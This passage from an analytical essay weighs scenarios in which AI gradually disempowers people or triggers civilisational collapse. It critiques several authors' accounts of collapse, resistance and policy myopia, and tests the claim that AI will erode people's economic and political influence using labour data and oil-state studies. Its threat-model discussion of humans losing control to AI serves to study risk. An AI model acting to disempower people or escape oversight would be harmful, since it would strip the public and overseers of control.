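| Insecurity | Criminals attack power grids through hijacked household devices, and small laboratories design deadlier pathogens | A company's experiment on using AI to design toxic compounds like the nerve agent VX | Evidence about chemical design; the rest is conjecture |
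| Surveillance and trust | Mass surveillance spreads to democracies, and people censor themselves | Spyware used against politicians and activists in Greece and Poland; a study of self-censorship | Documented in particular countries; the global spread is conjecture |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation eliminates nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth | None for either figure | Conjecture |
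| Rights infringement | Privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling become routine | Earlier research on biased AI systems | Bias is documented; its scale in 2040 is conjecture |
| Trigger | An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents | None | Conjecture |
| Cascade | Markets crash, riots spread and AI errors disrupt hospitals | Studies of the 2003 blackouts and of automated trading | Failures can spread within one network; spread across all of them is conjecture |
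| Collapse | Regional conflicts become wars, and recovery may be impossible | None | Conjecture |

The later steps of the scenario have less evidence behind them, and the steps that make the outcome existential have the least. Some of the citations also provide weaker support than they appear to. Kasirzadeh says the self-censorship study found a direct correlation with AI surveillance, but it was a qualitative study of Uganda and Zimbabwe, which can show how surveillance changes people's behaviour but can't establish a correlation across societies. The 2003 blackouts show how one failure can cause others, but they ended within days, so they are also evidence of recovery.

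She anticipates the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more connected, citing how a COVID-19 outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect shocks to spread further than they once did, but it doesn't show that recovery would fail, because connected countries can also send one another vaccines, fuel and engineers.

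Kasirzadeh gives no probability for any step and calls for simulations to develop the hypothesis. The scenario is most useful as a guide to monitoring. She proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She also cites research on early warning signs in ecology and climate science, where some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Researchers could therefore measure how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to recover from minor AI failures. Steadily shorter recovery times as AI spread would count against the hypothesis.

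### Conflict, mobilisation and reinterpretation

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises both this scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they contain feedback that reinforces the risk but none that counteracts it. In both, people watch society slide towards disaster without seriously opposing it, which he considers unlikely given how people reacted to earlier technologies.

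He thinks the scenarios leave out reinterpretation, in which people change their minds about what is happening to them. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers who believe the rumour withdraw their money. Similarly, a company may blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management. The consequences depend less on the true cause than on whom the public holds responsible.

Changed beliefs can then lead people to mobilise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. US screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won contract rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. He imagines open conflict between people whose living depends on AI companies and people who have lost work or autonomy because of them. The outcome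 could differ between the United States, the European Union and China, whose institutions have little in common.

His central idea is the "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI. This change could come before superhuman AI and might even prevent it. If many people believe a scenario of disempowerment, their reaction could therefore keep it from coming true.

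Jedlička overstates one point, since Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries and mentions in a footnote that some feedback may contain the damage for a while. But he is right about the role of resistance in her story, where nobody's opposition improves the situation. When citizens object to surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and when people riot, the crisis deepens.

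He also concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that present protests are too small to stop AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades. Events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. His argument gives good reason to expect several possible futures instead of one, but he doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

### Why resistance might fail

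The best reply is that resistance has to be effective as well as common. Kulveit and colleagues expect, or at least allow, that people will notice what is happening, but they give several reasons why people might still fail to stop it. Competitors would displace companies and governments that held back. Governments with powerful AI could influence what their citizens believe, which would make it harder for opponents to organise. Societies also need time to learn to handle new dangers, as they did with spam and online propaganda, and AI may create dangers faster than they can learn.

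Strikes would put much less pressure on employers. Suppose a strike that halts all of a studio's work costs it $10 million a week. If AI can keep 80 per cent of the work going, the cost drops to $2 million a week, and the studio can hold out five times as long for the same loss. The screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 won their rules on AI when it could not yet do most of their job.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Jedlička's social singularity would help if people acted on their fears while employers and governments still needed them. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people would gradually lose the ability to resist before they tried to. Governments would keep moving experts from long-term planning to the latest visible crisis, and would then rely on AI for the planning. By the time people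 wanted to challenge its decisions, nobody would know how. In Sahoo's simulation, safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions only delay the point of no return, from 15–20 years to 25–35. But the simulation assumes the disputed mechanisms, so these figures are not evidence that those mechanisms exist.

Polls and protests are poor evidence for either side, since both sides would expect many people to be angry. Researchers could learn more by comparing strikes in occupations where AI can do most of the work with strikes in similar occupations where it can't. If strikers win about as often in both, that supports Jedlička's view, but if they win less often as AI improves, that supports Kulveit and colleagues. Researchers could also check whether the rules that protesters have already won survive once AI becomes cheaper and the companies that want to use it become richer.

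### The arithmetic of steps and routes

If a story requires five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the full story has about a 33 per cent chance, but the same harm may come about in other ways. With three independent routes, each with a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leads to the harm is 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or about 70 per cent. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps in one story and defenders who point to many possible stories can therefore reach very different numbers without either making an arithmetical mistake.

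Small disagreements about each step also add up:

| Chance of each step | One route of five steps | At least one of three independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 22% |
| 80% | 33% | 70% |
| 90% | 59% | 93% |

Real routes are rarely independent. Suppose all three share one step, such as people losing influence once institutions stop needing their work, while the other four steps in each remain independent. The combined chance is then about 64 per cent. If the shared step has a 20 per cent chance instead of 80, the combined chance drops to 16 per cent. Adding more routes or making the other steps more likely can't raise it above 20 per cent as long as every route depends on the shared step.

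The number of steps in a scenario is partly the author's choice. Someone could divide a single step with an 80 per cent chance into ten smaller ones, give each of those 80 per cent and get a combined chance of 11 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed. To keep the original total, each smaller step would need a chance of about 98 per cent. Anyone who multiplies the chances of many steps should check that each one assumes the earlier steps have already happened.

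### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, because whenever the detailed version happens, the simpler version happens too. Yet people often find the detailed version easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy, and tested for it among mostly professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

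The suspension was easier to imagine because the invasion gave it a cause. People tend to judge a story by how well its parts fit together and to overlook the ways each part could fail to happen. In the perfect storm scenario, a reader who has pictured the blackout may find the market crash and the riots almost inevitable. But a collapse that begins with a cyberattack on three continents can't be more likely than a collapse from all possible causes combined.

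A scenario can still give readers good reason to raise their estimate of an outcome's probability if it shows a route to it that they hadn't considered. To help separate this from the effect of vivid writing, readers can write down a probability for the outcome alone before reading the scenario. Afterwards, they can list the ways each step might fail and note any route that was new to them.

### The dispute over probabilities

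Some critics think nobody should put numbers on such outcomes, at least when governments will act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can use past accidents, but no set of similar events exists for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with data on thousands of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed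 their minds.

When forecasters disagree about a rare danger, a good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1 per cent. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare dangers by a factor of thousands and still have an excellent record.

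The usual reply is that any decision implies a view of the probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 billion. A government that rejects it purely on cost is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1 per cent. A reader commenting on the essay also objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

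The reply shows that governments can't avoid the question, but it doesn't provide a reliable answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise the issue of legitimacy, arguing that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a better reason than an expert's hunch. They prefer policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. Their objection is weaker for many system-level harms than for extinction. Economists have seen labour shares fall before, and political scientists can study states that don't depend on their citizens' taxes. These comparisons are imperfect, but they give estimates some basis.

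In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting the evidence for an outcome, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance separately. In his example, someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one face in six, but up to four faces could have one. If they went by the visible faces alone, they would put the chance of a star at one in three, and that single number would hide how much they don't know.

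In the same way, two experts may both give a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, one with strong evidence, a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe and the rest against, and the other with almost no evidence either way. Applied to the perfect storm, this method would show some evidence for the spread of surveillance and almost none for or against the final collapse. It makes disagreements clearer, but a range from nearly zero to nearly one doesn't help a government decide what to do.

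### How AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts about AI's abilities and use are easier to check. Todd compared predictions with events over 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

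| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
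| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

*AI 2027* makes predictions specific enough to grade, which few scenarios do. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75. At 65 per cent, a development that the scenario places a year ahead takes about 18 months. The estimate depends on how one combines the measures, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 per cent even before the revision.

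These successes don't validate forecasts of what AI will do to society. The numerical predictions in *AI 2027* that its authors graded concern measures such as test scores, revenue and computing power, not how governments and workers respond. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will soon be able to do most office work, and a 10 per cent chance that this would leave most people without political influence. The chance of both is 5 per cent. If rapid progress raises the first figure to 90 per cent, the chance of both rises to 9 per cent, but the 10 per cent estimate is as uncertain as before.

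Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is only a mild test, since predicting little change over 18 months is often enough to get such questions right. The website AI Forecast Ledger has settled five prominent predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one was correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. These results illustrate how a system's abilities can improve quickly without changing a profession by the predicted date, but five predictions chosen for their prominence prove little, and one of the other misses was about AI's intelligence.

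Better forecasting tools may help with narrative scenarios. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet known whether they are as good at conditional questions, which make up most of a social scenario. An example is whether a parliament would restrict AI if it displaced a tenth of all workers. Answers to such questions can be scored only if the condition occurs.

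### Scenarios written by the people affected

Sociotechnical researchers also use scenarios, although many of them distrust speculation about distant risks. They often care more about who writes the scenarios. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) objected that predictions about generative AI came mostly from developers and researchers. They asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content producers to write short scenarios about how generative AI could harm the news and what might reduce the harm. They then sorted the harms and remedies into themes and compared the groups.

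Narrative scenarios can uncover harms that experts miss, because a freelance journalist, for example, knows things about commissioning and pay that an AI developer doesn't. They can't show how likely those harms are. Participants may repeat what they have recently read, so a theme that appears in half the stories may reflect a common worry rather than a likely event.

In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to write scenarios set before and after an EU rule requiring companies to disclose AI-generated content. They asked 234 people to rate the scenarios for qualities such as severity and plausibility. Participants thought the rule would reduce harms to work and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security. Their ratings measure how people expect the rule to work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

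Participatory writing could also supply some of what Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios. A researcher could stop the story at each step and ask clerks, nurses or union organisers what they would do next. Some might quit, some might strike, and others might accept the change because they have rent to pay. People don't always do what they say they would, so the researcher should compare the answers with what similar workers did when their employers brought in AI.

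## Combining the evidence on one claim: AI and people's economic influence

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce people's income from work and, through that, their influence on the state. No single study can test this, because the claim starts with what computers can do and ends with how governments treat their citizens. An analyst can still assess it by combining studies in a fixed order:

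1. Draw the claim as a chain of links.
2. Find the strongest kind of evidence that each link permits.
3. Use field studies to correct the assumptions of economic models.
4. Use the models to decide what to measure.
5. Choose indicators, thresholds and dates before the figures come out.
6. Update the probabilities when they do.

"Income from work" here means workers' pay as a share of national income, which can fall even while total pay rises. The share matters here because a government depends on workers largely to the extent that they receive the country's income. Someone worried about poverty would look at the level of pay instead.

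| Link | Best evidence | Indicator chosen in advance | Result that would count against the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | Tests on tasks from real jobs | Share of whole projects that AI completes to a professional standard | Little improvement by 2029 |
| Employers use AI instead of people | Payroll records, surveys and field studies | Total pay at firms that adopt AI, compared with similar firms that don't | No difference by 2029 |
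| Pay falls as a share of national income | National accounts, interpreted with a model | The official US labour share, 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 | Still above 51% in 2029, although AI use has spread |
| The state relies less on people's work | Budget records | Share of public revenue from taxes on wages | Share holds steady while the labour share falls |
| The state answers less to people | Comparisons between governments | How often policy changes when public opinion does | Just as often where taxes on wages matter least |

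The thresholds are examples, and another analyst might reasonably choose others.

The first link has the most support. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, cites an OpenAI test built from common tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks took professionals seven hours each on average. On 220 of them, expert judges rated the work of GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83 per cent of the time. But Lee points out that people may not use AI for everything it can do, because adoption also depends on costs, regulation and whether staff accept it. Tawil finds that forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and spread, and how many new jobs it will create, so a test of ability cannot settle the argument about jobs.

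### Young workers in US payroll records

The best-known sign that employers may be using AI instead of people comes from the payroll company ADP's data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed the records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

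Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. If young people's employment in the exposed groups had grown at the same rate, there would be 110 young workers in those groups for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, or 19 per cent fewer (89 / 110 = 0.81). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

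Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, so their employment fell because employers hired fewer of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. Base pay followed much the same trend in jobs exposed to AI as in other jobs, though the records don't include bonuses or company shares.

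Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. One reason for caution is that the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points, when they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. If employers lost interest in graduates for a reason other than AI, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, 9 points is the better estimate. But AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

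The pandemic also distorts the starting point. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 to explain. A return to normal should have ended in late 2022, when the earlier rise had been reversed, but the decline continued for more than three years after that.

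The gap may also be much smaller in the country as a whole, because ADP's records overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey. The survey estimate's confidence interval included zero (−5.5 to +1.1).

Even the full payroll gap would have little effect on national income. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 these groups had in 2022 is at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21), and a smaller share of total pay, because young people earn less than average. The finding matters more as a possible early sign than for its present size.

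### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

If AI is replacing young workers, the firms that use it should be cutting back on them most. The payroll data can't be used to test this, because the study classifies occupations by what AI could do and doesn't record which firms have adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could test it in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because they linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of earnings, hours and employment. Their 2024 survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and received replies from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces.

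They used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. If chatbot users' earnings rose by 6 per cent and those of similar non-users by 5.5 per cent, the estimated effect of chatbots would be half a percentage point. The comparison removes permanent differences between the groups but assumes that, without chatbots, both groups' earnings would have followed the same trend.

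The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages centred on zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't cut back on young workers more than others did. That is the best reason so far to doubt that AI explains the American gap.

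The Danish evidence doesn't rule out AI as a cause. About 40 per cent of employees had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to encourage it, so the comparison is between firms with more AI use and firms with less. Firms without AI may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected to need fewer, or because competitors with AI took their customers. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the American gap has continued to widen since.

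Humlum and Vestergaard also found considerable changes that do not show up in pay records. Eighty-five per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 per cent of users in workplaces with an active policy on chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation.

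### The missing white-collar jobs

A third approach compares the number of jobs with the number expected from an earlier trend. The Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, used it in November 2026 with RAISE US, a non-profit organisation that supports retraining. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off, which fits the payroll data.

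The size of the gap depends on the years used to calculate the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) estimated the gap at 2.3 million jobs for a group of office-based sectors, using hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019. The two counts may cover different jobs, but a trend that starts just after the 2008–09 recession also tends to be steeper than one that includes it. Neither count shows that AI caused the gap, and Irwin and Brown note that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

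RAISE US was set up to prepare workers for AI, so it has a reason to look for disruption. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners. This background is a reason to examine the choice of baseline, but it doesn't make the job counts wrong, since anyone can check them against official statistics.

Other American studies differ even on the direction of the effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts two of them. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI, while Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer young people just after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline in Tucker's data may have begun earlier. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found slower wage growth but no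 job losses in occupations that use AI heavily, which is almost the reverse of the payroll study's result.

### Correcting the model and choosing what to measure

Economic models of AI often have employers give each job to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Field studies suggest at least two corrections. The Finnish benefits project continued even though its AI tool repeatedly fell short, so an organisation's decision to adopt AI doesn't prove that AI is cheaper or better. Employees Ye and Ranganathan interviewed at a US technology company took on more work when AI saved them time, as most Danish users did. A model that counts every automated task as lost work will therefore exaggerate the early effect on jobs.

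The evidence supports only a limited correction. The Danish figure of 17 per cent is the share of users with any new task, whereas a model needs the number of new tasks for each task that AI takes over. To measure this, researchers would have to record how the same employees spend their week before and after their firm adopts AI. Employees who stay busy for a year or two may also still lose their jobs at the next reorganisation.

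Models can also help identify which quantity to measure. The payroll study found fewer young workers but little change in the trend of base pay, while Edlich and Slok found slower wage growth but no fewer workers. Either pattern would reduce total pay, so for a claim about the labour share it makes sense to track total pay in exposed occupations, including bonuses, rather than argue over whether the effect is on jobs or wages. Humlum and Vestergaard compared total wage bills at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and workplaces that didn't, and found no difference.

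Lee notes that causation may also run the other way, with labour shortages and rising wages leading firms to invest in AI. If hospitals adopt AI because they can't find enough nurses, nurses' pay will rise alongside AI use, and a simple comparison could hide a loss elsewhere. An indicator that compares adopters with similar non-adopters should match them on how hard it was for them to recruit before AI arrived.

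Choosing indicators in advance prevents people from picking whichever figure suits them later. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a dashboard of employment by age and AI exposure, based on the ADP records, which lets anyone follow the same measure over time. The payroll study shows why this is useful. Earlier versions reported a decline of 13 and then 16 per cent, and the latest reports 19. The first two figures came from a calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they can't be compared directly with the third. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain the change and report that the decline grew on the simpler measure from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

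The timing of the data also matters. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If so, a stable labour market during an expansion is only slightly reassuring, and an analyst should decide beforehand how to treat a recession year. One option is to compare the fall in AI-exposed jobs with the fall in other jobs, since a recession affects both.

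### Updating on muted data

So far the data on income from work are muted: there may be an effect on young people, but there has been no widespread loss of jobs or pay. Whether this should reassure anyone depends on what the alternatives predicted. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, for example, GDP barely differs before 2028. An analyst might begin with the following invented probabilities for a modest, a substantial and an extreme effect of AI:

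| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of muted data up to the end of 2026 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Probability after muted data | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| Chance of a sharp fall in the labour share by 2029 | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| Probability after a sharp fall | 4% | 35% | 61% |

The analyst updates each starting probability by multiplying it by the chance of the data under that scenario, which gives 0.36, 0.32 and 0.14. Dividing each product by their total, 0.82, gives updated probabilities of 44, 39 and 17 per cent. Several years of muted data have lowered the extreme scenario's probability by only three percentage points, because muted data up to now were also likely under that scenario.

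A sharp fall in the labour share by 2029 would be far more informative. It would raise the probability of the extreme scenario from 17 to 61 per cent and nearly rule out the modest one. The absence of such a fall is weak evidence in 2026, but by 2029 it would be strong evidence and would put the three scenarios at about 55, 40 and 4 per cent.

These results depend on the likelihoods as much as on the starting probabilities. Someone who thinks an extreme effect would probably have shown up by now might put the chance of muted data under that scenario at 30 per cent instead of 70. The scenario's probability then drops from 20 to 8 per cent. Two people can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same payroll study, but they should be able to say which number they disagree about. They should write down their likelihoods before the figures arrive, because it is easy to decide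 afterwards that the figures were likely under one's favourite scenario.

The starting probabilities matter less when the evidence is strong. A sceptic who begins with 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and accepts the likelihoods in the table, would put the extreme scenario at about 35 per cent after a sharp fall.

AI Frontiers argues that the calmest and the most alarming forecasts may describe successive phases of one transition, with ordinary job changes first and a restructured economy later. This would explain why today's data fit both. But if the later phase has no date, continued stability can never count as evidence against it. The calculation above avoids this problem only because it assumes that the extreme scenario would have a visible effect by 2029.

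### Governments that live on oil

Even if the labour share does fall sharply, labour statistics can't settle whether people would then lose influence on the state. To argue that they would, Kulveit and colleagues rely on a comparison with oil-funded states, where governments need their citizens' taxes less.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals were too, but exports of farm products were not. Ross considered three explanations: governments use low taxes and patronage to weaken demands for democracy, they spend oil revenue on security forces, or an economy built on oil doesn't bring about the social changes that usually lead to democracy. He found at least some support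 for each.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can confuse cause and effect. Weak institutions may make a country authoritarian and also keep it from developing industries other than oil, even if oil has no effect on its politics. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records going back as far as 1800. Countries that came to rely more on natural resources did not become more authoritarian, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

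Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of their oil industries and rulers could begin to live on the proceeds.

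If that explanation is right, the effect of AI on a state will depend on who collects the profits. A government that owns the AI systems, or can tax their owners heavily, would resemble an oil state after 1980. A government whose citizens lose their jobs to AI companies based abroad would resemble an oil state before the 1970s, because it would have less money and would still depend on what it could collect from its own people.

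*The Political Resource Curse* (David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark, 2014), another later study, limits the comparison further. It found that reliance on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on the survival of existing democracies. The usual example is Norway, which remained a democracy after finding oil. But it continued to tax its citizens heavily, so its record is weak evidence about a democracy that no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

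Cross-country studies also can't show whether taxation itself makes people demand more from their government. In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler tested this with an experiment in one Indonesian district. She randomly assigned some participants to an exercise that resembled paying tax and told others that the district's money was a windfall. Those in the tax group monitored the budget more. This supports one mechanism behind the oil findings, though the experiment didn't test whether officials would listen to citizens.

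The comparison's greatest weakness is that oil replaces taxes but not workers, while advanced AI might replace both. People could then lose more influence than in any case in the oil data. They could also lose less, because those who lose income would include lawyers, managers and civil servants, who know how to use courts and elections and would start with their rights intact.

For an established democracy, an analyst might therefore put the chance of a serious loss of influence at 5 per cent if AI has a modest effect, 10 per cent if it has a substantial one and 30 per cent if it has an extreme one. Using the scenario probabilities after muted data, the chance that the whole claim is true is 0.44 × 0.05 + 0.39 × 0.10 + 0.17 × 0.30, or about 11 per cent. After a sharp fall in the labour share, it would be about 22 per cent. No labour-market figure could raise it above 30 per cent, because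 the link to the state would be uncertain even if the extreme scenario were certain. At that point, another study of wages would be less useful than a study of how governments behave when their revenue stops depending on wages.

### Correlation and mechanism

Updating requires numbers that an analyst may have to invent. Philosophers of science have proposed a rule that avoids them. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim normally requires showing both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. This approach is now called evidential pluralism.

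Medical researchers have learned to look for evidence of both a mechanism and a correlation. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. The mechanism was plausible, but in a randomised trial the drugs increased deaths. A correlation alone can also mislead, because other differences between the groups being compared may have produced it.

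Payroll records establish a correlation between AI exposure and falling employment among young workers, though its size across the whole country is uncertain. The proposed explanation is that firms use AI for tasks they used to give to junior staff. The decline is concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks on its own, which supports this explanation, but in Denmark, firms that adopted AI did not cut back more than other firms, which counts against it. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that AI caused the decline. The most useful new study would compare American firms that have adopted AI with similar firms that haven't.

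The rule is less useful for the claim about the state. Nobody can observe a correlation between an economy without human work and a government's behaviour before such an economy exists, so anyone who followed the rule strictly would have to call the claim unestablished until it came true. The rule also sets no standard for how strong each kind of evidence must be, and it includes no method for handling two mechanisms that work in opposite directions, as when AI lowers people's pay but helps them organise against the government.

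### Rating confidence in field studies

Health researchers have a separate method for findings from interviews and observation. Simon Lewin and colleagues described it in *Using Qualitative Evidence in Decision Making for Health and Social Interventions* (2015). It is called GRADE-CERQual, after GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence. Reviewers collect all the qualitative studies on a subject, write down each finding and ask four things about it:

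- Do the studies behind it have serious flaws in their methods?
- Does the finding fit the data in those studies, including cases that point the other way?
- Are the data rich enough, and from enough people and places?
- Do the studies concern the same kind of setting as the decision?

They start from high confidence and lower it to moderate, low or very low as problems accumulate.

Ye and Ranganathan's study and the fieldwork on Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital both support the finding that organisations which adopt AI tend to give their staff more work instead of employing fewer people. But Ye and Ranganathan's research is still in progress, and the Sepsis Watch fieldwork involved people close to the developers. Both studies cover only a handful of teams, one predates generative AI, and neither site was chosen because it had cut staff. A reviewer would probably rate confidence in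 the finding as low. It may well be true of other workplaces, but the evidence is too weak for a planner to rely on.

This rating is useful because it separates a weak finding from a weak type of study. However, it covers only whether a finding reasonably represents what happens, not how often it happens or how large its effect is. An analyst can't put "low confidence" into the calculation for the labour share, but can use the rating to decide which of a model's assumptions to vary most widely.

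### Pricing a scenario

Engineers and insurers do produce numbers for events with little or no history. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt their methods to AI in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that should be related to the risk.
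5. Ask experts how much AI changes each quantity at a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, by running the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges.

In its simplest form, the risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm each success does. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 150 and the success rate to 4 per cent, the expected loss triples to $30 million.

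Murray and colleagues developed the method for cyberattacks and similar dangers, and do not claim that it works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. A gradual fall in the labour share does not involve attempts that can be counted or a point at which one succeeds. Political influence also has no agreed unit, so nobody can add up the losses.

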